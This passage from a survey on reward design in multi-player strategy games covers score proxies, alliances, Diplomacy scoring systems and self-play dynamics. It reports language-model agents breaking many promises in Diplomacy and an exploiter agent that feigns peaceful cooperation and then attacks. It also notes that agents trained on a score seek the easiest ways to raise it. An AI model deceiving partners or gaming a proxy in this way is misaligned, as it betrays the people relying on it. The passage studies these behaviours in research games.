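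This is likely because conquest adds cities, citizens, land and wonders, which the score counts. A diplomatic victory requires votes and a culture victory requires tourism, so a player can be close to either without having a large empire. The bias towards conquest is not visible in the good overall figure, but an agent trained on the score would get its most reliable guidance when it was conquering.

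Even the figure of 0.825 may overstate how well the score would work as a reward. The players in these games were trying to win, and their scores rose as a by-product. An agent trained to raise the score would look for the easiest ways to do so, and its high scores would then be less reliable predictors of winning. Chen and colleagues tested only prediction and did not train any players on the score.

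#### Which features predict victory

The 23 features fall into nine groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Science | Technologies behind the leader; science output |
| Culture | Policies behind the leader; culture output; tourism |
| Economy | Gold income; production |
| Growth | Cities; food; population |
| Religion | Faith output; share of the world's cities following the player's religion |
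| Influence | World Congress votes; allied city-states; defensive pacts; declared friendships |
| War | Military strength; share of the permitted army in use; current wars; truces |
| Welfare | Happiness; war weariness |
| Score | Share of all players' total score |

The logistic regression is the easiest estimator to interpret because it adds up the features with fixed weights. Its largest coefficients are −0.69 for technologies behind the leader, +0.53 for share of the score and −0.44 for policies behind the leader. The features are standardised, so before a final calibration step, falling one standard deviation further behind in technology halves a player's odds of winning, and gaining one standard deviation in score share multiplies them by 1.7. The next largest coefficients are for share of cities (+0.31) and share of World Congress votes (+0.26). Being in more wars lowers the odds slightly.

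Not all the coefficients make sense on their own. The one for science output is negative (−0.17), as if producing more science made a player less likely to win. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the features: a player with high science output usually has few technologies to catch up on, and the regression has already counted that advantage. Copying these weights into a reward would be risky because the agent would be penalized for producing more science.

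To study the AttentionMLP, which compares all the players in a game, Chen and colleagues replaced one group of features at a time with values from other turns and measured how much the log loss rose. The estimator depended most on growth, score and influence, and their relative importance varied with the type of victory. The war features mattered little, even in games that ended in domination. They suggest that the score already captures most of a military advantage, and that a single turn shows too little of how a campaign is going. The test measures what the estimator relies on, not what causes victory, so it doesn't show that armies are unimportant.

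Learned estimators also have trouble when the lead changes during a game. Chen and colleagues averaged each player's estimated chance of winning over the game, giving later turns more weight. In 146 of the 551 games, or 26.5%, the eventual winner was not the player whom this average rated strongest. A player can, for example, win a surprise science victory after spending most of the game behind. In about a quarter of games, then, a reward for being ahead on average would favour somebody other than the winner. This figure describes whole-game averages rather than the error rate at any particular turn, and predictions improve as a game goes on.

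### Scoreboard traps

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* measures how often the current score points the wrong way about the future. It defines a scoreboard trap as a pair of positions, s⁺ and s⁻, such that

Score(s⁺) > Score(s⁻) and Y(s⁺) < Y(s⁻)

Y is a player's average final score from a given position. To estimate it, the researchers saved a Freeciv position and let the game's built-in computer players finish the game eight times. Suppose that on turn 40 one player has 30 points and a player in another game has 24. If the first position leads to an average of 90 points and the second to 110, the pair is a trap because the player with the lower current score finishes higher on average.

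The outcome Y in this definition is the player's own score at the end of a 120-turn game. The study therefore shows that scores during the game mispredict later scores, but it does not test which player wins or by which route. A player could avoid every scoreboard trap and still lose to an opponent who wins by spaceship. Y also depends on who plays the rest of the game, just as the value of a position depends on the policy followed from it. A strong position would look weak if the computer players failed to use it.

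For the main Freeciv measurement, the researchers recorded 40 games and took a position every five turns from turn 10 to turn 115. They compared positions from different games that were at most ten turns apart, and kept only pairs whose future scores clearly differed. Of nearly 58,000 such pairs, 26% were traps. The figure was 27% under Freeciv's classic rules. They measured seven other games in a similar way, using the number that each game displays or that players commonly count:

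| Game | Current measure | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |
| Settlers of Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the table | 18% |
| Freeciv (default rules) | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Score | 31% |
| Go (9×9 board) | Area | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

A trap rate above 50% means that the lower-scoring position usually leads to the better outcome. In Othello, an agent would therefore do better to prefer the position with fewer discs. The ranking of games is only a rough guide, because the researchers used different programs, some deliberately weak, to play the games to the end.

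#### When traps occur

In Freeciv, traps are most common early on. The rate falls from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 29% around the middle and 8% in the last tenth. Early investments add little to a player's score at first but have plenty of time to pay off. Near the end, players have already earned most of their final score. This is a problem for a learner because early decisions take the longest to show their consequences and are where it most needs guidance. The pattern differs in other games. On the small Go board, the rate rises from 0 in the first tenth to 58% near the middle before falling again.

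Unequal starting land cannot be the only cause of traps, because they also occur between games that start from the same position. The researchers compared pairs of games from their own training runs that began from the same saved position and had reached the same turn. Between turns 50 and 69, 22% of these pairs were traps, compared with 4% of pairs from different starts. From turn 90 onwards, the figures were 7% and 1%. When the starting positions are the same, differences in score come from the agent's own choices, and the score is a less reliable guide to those choices. This matters for training methods that run several games from one position and reinforce the better ones, because they make the same kind of comparison.

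The evidence on longer games is weaker. In sets of ten games on small maps, the average correlation between current and final score fell from 0.81 in 60-turn games to 0.12 in 80-turn games, and the trap rate rose from 30% to 54%. Yet the main sample of 120-turn games had a trap rate of only 26%. Ten games per length are too few to establish a trend, and length is clearly not the only factor.

#### Language models fall for the same traps

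Freeciv scores also misled frontier models, although a model that understood the game might be able to discount them. The researchers gave five frontier models from OpenAI written descriptions of two positions and asked which would lead to the better outcome. The descriptions listed every player's score, along with the evaluated player's gold, technologies, cities and units. The models chose correctly on 79–82% of pairs that were not traps but on only 26–34% of traps, where random guessing would give 50%. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent of the five, did best. Warning the models that visible scores can mislead raised the range on traps only to 32–38%.

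These results suggest that the models rely heavily on the score but do not always follow it. A judge that always picked the higher score would get every trap wrong and every other pair right. If 26% of pairs were traps, that rule would be correct 74% of the time. At its measured accuracies, GPT-6 Astra would be correct about 69% of the time on the same mixture. Its knowledge of the game would help it judge some traps correctly but cause it to misjudge a larger number of ordinary pairs.

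The failure isn't inevitable. GPT-6 Astra was right on 49% of traps from Freeciv's classic rules, while the other four models were right on 20–29%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on replayed outcomes got 77.5% of the original traps right, so the descriptions must have contained at least some of the necessary information.

#### How much harm the score does in training

A trap rate of 26% also means that the score gets nearly three quarters of pairs right. In the full 120-turn games played by the researchers' own agents, the rank correlation between current and final score rose from about 0.35 between turns 10 and 29 to 0.78 between turns 50 and 69, and 0.98 at the end. The score ranked positions better than the specially trained judge in every part of these games. Much of what earns points early, such as a technology or a surviving citizen, still earns them on turn 120.

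The researchers trained one agent on the current score and another on the final score alone, in four phases that began closer and closer to the start of the game. Averaged over three training runs, the gains in final score were:

| Turns left at the start | Trained on current score | Trained on final score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 120 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

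Training on the current score did badly in the phase with 80 turns left, when an agent starts on turn 40 and traps are still common. It did better than training on the final score alone in the shortest phase and in the full game. After all four phases, the two agents' average final scores were almost equal, at 23.3 and 23.2. Both agents were aiming for a high final score, so the experiment doesn't show whether either became more likely to win by conquest, by spaceship or in any other way.

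## How do cooperation and competition coexist when few players can win?

All the players in a 4X game can raise their scores together, but usually only one can win. Rivals still trade, sign treaties and fight wars as allies, often for good reason. Cooperation can help a player even in a zero-sum game, because one player's gain may not hurt all the others equally.

Suppose three equally strong players compete for a prize of 1. If each plays for itself, each expects a reward of 1/3. If two of them instead join forces to eliminate the third and then fight each other, each ally expects 1/2 and the third player expects 0. The total is still 1, so the allies' gain of 1/6 each comes from the third player's loss of 1/3. In a six-player game such as Terra Nova, three allies who shut out the other three would each double their chance of winning from 1/6 to 1/3.

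With two players, anything that helps one hurts the other, so they have no reason to cooperate. With three or more, the players' chances of winning still add up to a fixed total, but two of them can both gain at the others' expense. Such alliances are unstable because each ally would prefer the whole prize to half of it, and the victim, who expects nothing, could offer one ally a 60% chance of winning to change sides and still keep 40%. A designer could give every member of a fixed team the same reward, but in these games players choose their partners during play.

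### Why learning agents fail to form alliances

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) tested whether reinforcement learning agents discover alliances. They define an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to, either greed, because betraying a cooperative partner earns more reward, or fear, because being betrayed would leave them worse off. The researchers generated 1,000 random three-player games with a fixed total reward and two actions per player. In 54% of the games, the third player could act in a way that created an alliance dilemma for the other two.

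Their Matching game shows how fear prevents an alliance. Each player chooses A or B. If all three choose the same, each receives 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out receives 0 and the other two receive 1/2 each. Suppose one player always chooses A. The other two would do best by both choosing B, but neither can be sure of the other. If the partner chooses B with probability x, then

reward for choosing B = x/2

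reward for choosing A = x/2 + (1 − x)/3

Choosing A is better unless the partner is certain to choose B, when both choices are equally good. An agent that keeps adjusting its policy to increase its reward therefore moves towards choosing A. In the simulations, both learners ended up choosing A, with 1/3 each, unless they started out allied.

In the longer Gifting game, each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and must give away or discard one every turn. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, which tied players share. A gift helps only its recipient, so three independent learners soon discarded all their chips and split the prize three ways, although two players who exchanged chips would have received 1/2 each. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's choices, the copied learner began giving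 chips away, and the pair shared the prize. The learner could join existing cooperation, but learners did not start it on their own.

Contracts solved the problem by making deals between players binding. In the first version, each player could propose a deal on every turn, naming a partner and an action for each of the two. If two proposals matched, the game forced both players to carry them out. Two agents with access to contracts consistently shut out a third agent without it. When all three had access, they competed for partners.

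In the second version, players could break their promises, but anyone who failed to keep one within six time steps lost a point. This version was harder to learn because agents that were still acting almost at random broke most of their promises, so they learned to sign nothing. The researchers had to make them propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. Alliances then formed, although the agents gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

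A contract over single moves would be far too detailed for Freeciv, and Hughes and colleagues expect the same problem in any larger environment. But the experiment suggests a use for the treaties that 4X games already have. If the rules penalize breaking a treaty, a learning agent can rely on the treaty before it has any other reason to trust its partner.

### When the total can change

Whether a 4X game is general-sum depends partly on how the designer rewards each ending. If the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 0, the rewards add up to 1 whenever somebody wins. But in Terra Nova, six players who fight each other to a standstill can reach the turn limit without a winner, in which case they all lose and the total is 0. Civilization VI's score victory prevents this, so its total is always 1, except in ties.

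Alliances alone don't make a game general-sum, as the three-player example shows, though Qi and colleagues gave them as the reason for calling CivRealm general-sum. A shared victory can make a game general-sum. Freeciv21's default rules let allied survivors win together, but they don't determine how much reward each winner should receive. Three allied winners could receive 1 each, for a total of 3, or divide a single prize into 1/3 each, which keeps the total at 1.

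How the reward is assigned among winners affects whom an agent will accept as an ally. If every winner receives 1, adding an ally doesn't reduce anyone's reward, and agents may learn to admit all their remaining rivals, as far as the rules allow, and end the game peacefully. If the winners split a total reward of 1, each new member reduces the others' shares. Two allies who expect 1/2 each then have a reason to exclude a third player if they can win without it.

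#### Trade

Trade can enlarge both partners' economies even if only one of them can win. In Terra Nova, players can exchange resources, gold and promises of peace. The maps encourage trade because each player's region has plenty of one resource that is rare elsewhere. McInroe says that players who don't trade will quickly fall behind those who do, and lists Terra Nova and Diplomacy as games where refusing to cooperate is a serious disadvantage. The claim about trade describes the game's design and does not come from an experiment comparing agents that trade with agents that don't.

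A simple model shows how the claim could be true even though trade can't raise every player's chance of winning. Suppose six players each have an economy of size 100, trading adds 20 to a player's economy, and a player's chance of winning equals its share of the combined economy.

| Who trades | Chance for a player who trades | Chance for a player who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 16.7% |
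| Two players | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| Five players | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| All six | 16.7% | – |

When all six players trade, everyone is richer but nobody is more likely to win. If one player alone refuses, its chance of winning falls from 16.7% to 14.3%. In the model, a player should still refuse some deals. If a deal adds 10 to one player's economy and 60 to another's, the first player's chance of winning falls from 16.7% to 16.4%. An agent rewarded for economic growth would accept this deal, while an agent rewarded for winning would not.

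Trade may also help a rival toward a particular kind of victory. In Terra Nova, a player wins a culture victory when its tourism overtakes each rival's culture, and a trade route to a rival speeds up that tourism. A route that brings both players the same amount of gold may therefore bring one of them much closer to winning. To judge the offer, the other player needs some idea of which victory its partner is pursuing. The decision matters most for the last rival whose culture is still ahead, because only that rival is still preventing the victory.

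### What a player receives for not winning

Rewards for players who don't win can matter as much as the reward for winning. Diplomacy is a clear example. Its board has 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets. A player wins outright by controlling 18, but the survivors can also agree to a draw. Suppose that three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres.

Under draw-size scoring, the survivors share the prize equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with C centres receives C² divided by the sum of all the players' squares. If three players hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, the leader receives 17²/(17² + 10² + 7²) = 289/438, or about 0.66. A third system, *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, replaces C² with C² + 4C + 16 and divides 100 points in proportion to this quantity. Eliminated players are included in the division but don't receive their shares.

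| Scoring of a draw | 17 centres | 10 centres | 7 centres | Outright win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wins count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw-size | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sum-of-squares | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Tournament formula | 54 points | 23 points | 14 points | 75 points |

Draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring both divide a fixed prize, so the game remains zero-sum, as *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) points out. Under the tournament formula, the total varies. The players as a group score more from the draw, which gives the three survivors about 91 points between them, than from an outright win, which gives the winner 75 points and everybody else a tenth of a point per year.

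The best player to attack also depends on the scoring system. Under draw-size scoring, capturing one more centre doesn't in itself change a player's score, but eliminating the weakest player raises the other two from 1/3 to 1/2. Under sum-of-squares scoring, every centre affects the score. If the player with 10 centres takes one from the player with 7, the attacker rises from 0.23 to 0.27 and the other falls from 0.11 to 0.08. The leader also falls slightly, from 0.66 to 0.65, although it loses no centres. A leader that can't win outright therefore prefers its rivals to be evenly matched.

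Experienced players describe similar effects. According to *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series on a Diplomacy blog, draw-size scoring makes players try to reduce the number of survivors. It also makes them cautious, so they seldom break an alliance to try for an outright win. A later part of the series says that sum-of-squares scoring exaggerates small differences between players but produces fewer dull games. In the forum thread *Moderate scoring systems*, a player complains that sum-of-squares scoring gives those with one or two centres almost no reason to fight for survival, while stronger players fight over centres with no strategic value. In the same thread, RoganJosh (2022) repeats another player's more basic objection that unequal scoring changes the object of the game, because the rulebook says that survivors "share equally in a draw".

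These are impressions rather than measurements, and the arithmetic does not entirely support them. The leader would gain 0.67 by turning the draw into a win under draw-size scoring but only 0.34 under sum-of-squares scoring, so draw-size scoring should make a player with 17 centres bolder. The complaint about sum-of-squares scoring in *Moderate scoring systems* suggests why players might still be cautious. An attempt to win can hinder others who are finishing off a weak player, and if it fails, more players survive to share the draw and each share is smaller.

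Rewarding final placings in a 4X game is meant to give losing agents something to learn from, but it can remove the main check on the leader. Suppose a win is worth 1, second place 0.4 and last place 0, and the player in second place can attack the leader, with a 20% chance of winning the game and an 80% chance of finishing last. If only victory counts, attacking is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0, so the player attacks. With the reward for second place, waiting is worth 0.4, so the player lets the leader win.

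### Kingmaking

A player who can no longer win may still decide who does, which players call kingmaking. Suppose the Diplomacy player with 7 centres can either stop the leader from taking an eighteenth centre or let the leader take it and win. Stopping the leader earns 0.33 under draw-size scoring and 0.11 under sum-of-squares scoring, while letting the leader win earns 0. If only wins count, both choices earn 0, so the player has no incentive to prefer either, even though the choice decides whether the leader wins.

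*Scoring Draws*, an article for Diplomacy players, describes a similar position that its author faced. France was close to winning, and the five other survivors could either work together to stop it or let it win. One of them finished with six centres and another with two, but the article argues that each had the same power to prevent a French victory. It therefore proposes sharing a draw among alliances instead of individual countries. If France and the alliance against it shared the draw equally, and the five allies divided their half equally, France would receive 1/2 and each ally 1/10.

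Players in 4X games can be kingmakers too. In Freeciv, a player with no hope of winning can still stop a rival's spaceship by capturing the rival's capital, which gives another player a chance to win. In Terra Nova, such a player can open or refuse a trade route to the cultural leader. A reward based only on wins doesn't guide either decision.

In Hughes and colleagues' Gifting game, once two players were reliably exchanging chips during training, the third could not change its reward. It had first learned to discard its chips, but its choices then began to fluctuate at random because only the training method's small bonus for unpredictability was left to guide it. This did no harm, since the other two had already secured their draw. In a 4X game, a player left without guidance in the same way could decide who wins, and an agent training against such players would receive wins and losses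 that had little to do with its own play.

### Self-play and other people's conventions

An agent can know exactly what each ending is worth and still cooperate badly because it mispredicts what its partners will do. The best evidence comes from no-press Diplomacy, in which players can communicate only through their moves. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, but the support works only if the two orders match exactly. Several joint attacks may be equally good, as long as both players choose the same one.

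In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games or intermediate rewards. On each turn, DORA samples promising orders for every player and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting positions. It then computes an approximate equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player would gain by changing only their own policy. Training teaches the networks to predict these equilibria and their values. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat leading human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78% over 26 games.

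The full seven-player game produced different results. The researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. If the two agents were equally good, the single copy would score 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent trained on human games, and HumanDNVI-NPU started from human games and improved through self-play.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
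| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |

The results suggest that each group had settled on its own conventions for cooperating, which outsiders couldn't follow. If DORA were simply weak, SearchBot would have done better against it. Even the two DORA runs, which differed only in their random starting point, did badly when they played together. Self-play can also cycle between strategies without settling, but that apparently didn't happen here.

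In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the agent finds. An equilibrium policy has no such guarantee with seven players, and one that does well when playing with copies of itself may do poorly when the other players use different policies.

#### Keeping close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used human games to keep self-play from drifting away from human conventions. They first trained a network to imitate human players, then gave each simulated player an adjusted reward:

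adjusted reward = expected reward − λ × KL(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is the policy that imitates human play, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A player with a large λ (lambda) stays close to human habits, while one with a small λ mostly pursues the reward. The method draws λ at random for each simulated player, so the agent learns to expect a mixture of people, some more calculating than others. Because the agent itself then plays with a very small λ, it can expect humans to play like humans without copying their mistakes.

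The researchers tested two versions of this agent, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. The other two agents in the tournament were DORA and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against the imitation of human play. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Each agent played 50 games under sum-of-squares scoring.

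| Agent | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points |

Both versions of Diplodocus clearly beat DORA, but the margins of error are too wide to show that they were better than BRBot or the best humans. In a separate test against a mixed population of agents, Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%. An agent that started from human play and then trained by ordinary self-play scored only 15%, so human games seem to help most when they keep influencing the agent throughout training.

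This remedy needs a large collection of human games, which a new environment such as Terra Nova may not have. An agent that has traded only with copies of itself could plausibly misjudge which deals people will accept and honour. The experiments tested cooperation in battle, not trade or treaties, so they don't show how serious this problem would be in a 4X game.

### Rewarding peace instead of victory

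Mukobi and colleagues changed the goal of Diplomacy. In their version, Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns welfare points every winter equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A player with six centres earns nothing if it has six units, but 4 points a year if it has two. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no declared winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Everyone gains if everyone disarms, so the game is general-sum.

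Disarming also leaves a player open to attack. In a simplified version of the game with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium if the others threaten to seize an attacker's centres. Disarming earlier is better for everyone but requires more coordination, because the players must be able to rearm together and punish an attacker. But if everybody disarms two years before the final year, an attacker can profit before the others have time to respond.

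A simpler alternative would fix the length of an ordinary game and give each player a reward equal to the square root of its number of centres. Conquest would then reduce the total reward. Seven players with equal shares of the 34 centres would receive about 15.4 in total, three players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would receive 9.9, and a single player with all 34 would receive 5.8. Mukobi and colleagues suspect that players would claim the unowned centres and then hardly move, so the game would require less cooperation than negotiating disarmament does.

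In ten-year games between seven copies of the same language model, GPT-4 earned the most welfare of the 2023 models tested, while many of the others did no better than random play. GPT-4 agents took far fewer centres from each other than they did in standard Diplomacy. Welfare was also higher in games with more rounds of messages.

The welfare reward made cooperation worthwhile, but the peaceful agents were easy to exploit. The researchers built an exploiter that behaved like a GPT-4 agent until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy trained by reinforcement learning for ordinary Diplomacy and began taking centres. Once it had more than ten centres, or two years remained, it disarmed again and collected welfare points. A single exploiter among seven players could profit this way. The victims often continued to disarm and attributed peaceful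 motives to the exploiter long after it had attacked.

### Language models as allies and rivals

Later language models have played standard Diplomacy with messages. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each tested model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The games could last until 1925, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Each model received a game score:

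game score = years survived + supply centres + years remaining at the time of a win

The last term is zero for a player who doesn't win. A player who reaches 18 centres in 1925 therefore scores only one point more than a player who survives until 1925 with 17. The ranking mostly measures survival and territory, plus the speed of any win, and a model could rank well without winning often.

Alliances seemed to restrain the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, which stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army. With negotiation, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without negotiation, it scored 3.1 points more, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment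 doesn't isolate the effect of o3's obligations to its allies, because removing negotiation changed other things too.

They also used GPT-4o to identify promises in four models' messages and check them against the orders that followed. Over eight games per model, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Models broke about 60–78% of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, but 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral. A player can often stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting another player uses up a unit for the turn.

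Not every broken promise was a betrayal, because the count included failures to act, and models in the main test submitted invalid orders 6–14% of the time. The automated judge was also only moderately consistent. A clearer pattern is that relationships with other players generally worsened as a model gained centres, as expected in a game where a strong ally is also the player most likely to win.

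In *Digital Player*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the closest experiment in a 4X game. They ran 50 four-player games of Unciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization, with four versions of an agent based on GPT-3.5. The language model handled diplomacy and broad priorities, while Unciv's own computer player moved the units. In each game, a typical agent proposed about 30 alliances and between 12 and 23 research agreements.

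| Proposal | Share accepted, lowest to highest version |
|---|---|
| Research agreement | 73–77% |
| Alliance | 32–60% |
| Joint attack on a common enemy | 0–13% |

The agents agreed to joint research much more readily than to joint attacks on a third player. The version that could simulate the consequences of a decision and reflect on past games had the highest acceptance rate for alliances and the highest score, 39.2, compared with 17.6 for the simplest version. Its proposals may have succeeded because it was already strong, so the result doesn't show that diplomacy caused its lead.

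Wang and colleagues' results also do not show that diplomacy helped the agent win. The researchers scored the games by each civilization's strength because the victory conditions were too difficult to reach. The four average scores add up to almost exactly 100, so they appear to be shares of a fixed total. If so, a research agreement that strengthened every player by the same proportion would not have changed any player's score.

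### Should computer rivals play to win?

Soren Johnson, the lead designer of Civilization IV, argued in a talk called *Playing to Lose* that computer rivals that play purely to win spoil diplomacy. A person who has kept a treaty for 200 turns expects that history to affect how the rival behaves, but a rival that cares only about winning will break the treaty as soon as that improves its chances. If the human player is ahead, all the computer players may have the same reason to turn on that player, however friendly they were before. Such behaviour is sensible under a reward for winning, but it makes friendship pointless for the human player.

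Strong play and good cooperation can go together, since an agent that needs allies has a reason to be a useful ally. After the no-press Diplomacy tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to judge the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. Each expert picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each also picked a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

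The reply is weaker near the end of a game, when an ally can offer little more help and may be the only obstacle to victory. It also relies on a game scored by sum-of-squares, where an agent could earn points without winning. A designer who wants loyal computer players in Civilization could reward shared victories or kept treaties, but agents trained this way will sometimes pass up a win.

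## Why does training settle on one route, and how can others be kept open?

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that outsiders don't share, as the two DORA runs did in Diplomacy. They can settle on a route to victory similarly. If one route brings wins earlier than the others, the agent practises it more and never becomes good enough at the others to make them worth choosing. If its rivals are learning too, the best route may change as they do, and an agent that keeps adjusting to them may forget how to play the routes it has left behind.

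### How an early lead becomes permanent

Suppose an untrained Freeciv agent heads for conquest in half of its games and for space in the other half. It wins 10% of its conquest games, because even a clumsy attack sometimes captures a capital, but only 1% of its science games, because half a spaceship is worth nothing. A simplified training rule gives each route a share of the next 1,000 games equal to its share of the wins so far:

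| Batch | Conquest games | Science games | Expected conquest wins | Expected science wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 909 | 91 | 91 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 990 | 10 | 99 | 0.1 |

By the third batch, the agent has almost stopped playing for science. The table holds the win rates constant, but in practice the gap would widen, because the agent would get better at conquest and not at science. With enough practice, it might have won 60% of games through science and only 50% through conquest, but it would play for science too rarely to reach that level. Real training methods make smaller adjustments and usually reward some unpredictability, which slows this process but may not prevent it.

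The same thing can happen in a game with one victory condition. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on AlphaStar, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them naively, it does worse, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a shorter account of the project, calls this a "vicious cycle", in which a valid strategy appears less and less effective because the agent has abandoned it.

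The most relevant experiment used 7 Wonders Duel, a two-player card game with three kinds of victory. A player can win by collecting six different scientific symbols, by pushing a pawn along a military track to the opponent's capital, or by having the most points (a civilian victory). In *Learning to Play 7 Wonders Duel Without Human Supervision*, Paolini, Moreschini and colleagues (2024) trained an agent called ZeusAI to predict and pursue wins of any kind. ZeusAI searched possible continuations before each move and learned from about 420,000 games against itself.

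ZeusAI needed about 100,000 games to learn that scientific victory was viable. The researchers attribute the delay to the very sparse reward for collecting a varied set of symbols. Until then, they could beat ZeusAI fairly consistently. After training, 61.7% of its games against itself ended in civilian victories, 21.4% in scientific ones and 16.9% in military ones. The shares among good human players were similar, at 58.0%, 25.6% and 16.4%. ZeusAI also won 26 of 38 games against top players.

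An agent trained on wins alone can therefore abandon an early preference for one route. But ZeusAI had some help from its first 35,000 training games, which came from three simple rule-based players, one of which collected scientific cards and another military cards. Paolini and colleagues report no training run without these games, so it isn't clear how much longer ZeusAI would have taken to discover the scientific route by itself.

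### When the best route depends on the opponent

Even an agent that has mastered every route may be unable to settle on a best one. For example, in a two-player game, conquest might beat science, science might beat culture, and culture might beat conquest, each with probability 0.7. Two players on the same route would each win half the time.

| Chance of winning | Against conquest | Against science | Against culture |
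|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Science | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Culture | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Let the opponent choose conquest, science and culture with probabilities c, s and u. Then

chance of winning by conquest = 0.5 + 0.2(s − u)

chance of winning by science = 0.5 + 0.2(u − c)

chance of winning by culture = 0.5 + 0.2(c − s)

The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so each player wins half the time at an equilibrium. No route can win more than half the time against the opponent's mixture, or a player would switch to it. The probabilities must therefore satisfy s ≤ u, u ≤ c and c ≤ s, so all three are equal. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each route one third of the time.

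An agent that trains only against its latest copy cycles through the routes without settling on a stable strategy, which DeepMind describes as "chasing its tail". If it starts with conquest, it learns to beat that with culture, then culture with science, then science with conquest. Each new version wins 70% of its games against the previous one, so training appears to be making progress. But each version also loses 70% of its games against the version two before it, and the fourth version plays conquest again, like the first.

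The cycle arises because players commit to a route before they know the opponent's choice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, but may oscillate in games with hidden information. In 7 Wonders Duel, both players see the same information, so ZeusAI's success is little evidence about cycles. In a 4X game, a player can hide an army or a half-finished spaceship, though good scouting would reduce the opponent's need to guess.

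### Keeping old opponents

One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train an agent against all its earlier versions equally often. In the three-route example, an agent that has played conquest and then culture meets each in half its games. Culture wins 60% of games against this mixture, science 50% and conquest 40%, so the agent stays with culture for another round instead of switching to science. Over many rounds, the collection of past versions approaches an equal mixture of the three routes. The latest version may still follow a single route, so only the collection as a whole is hard to exploit.

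Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It keeps a population of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture of the policies, such as an equilibrium among them.
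3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

If the population begins with conquest alone, the method solves the three-route example in three rounds:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium within the population | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conquest | Conquest | Culture |
| 2 | Conquest, culture | Culture | Science |
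| 3 | Conquest, culture, science | One third each | No route wins more than half |

The agent that trained against its latest copy went through the same routes in the same order. PSRO stops in the third round because it keeps its old policies and can compute a mixture of all three.

In a real game, each best reply requires a long training run, which can itself settle on one route too early. If the best reply to culture is science but the new policy never finishes a spaceship, PSRO won't add science to the population. Keeping old opponents prevents cycles, but it doesn't ensure that an agent learns a difficult route.

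Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster approximation of PSRO on a two-player game of laser tag. The approximation trains a fixed number of policies in parallel. They first trained pairs of agents independently, then swapped partners between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The table gives the average reward with the original partner and with a partner from another run.

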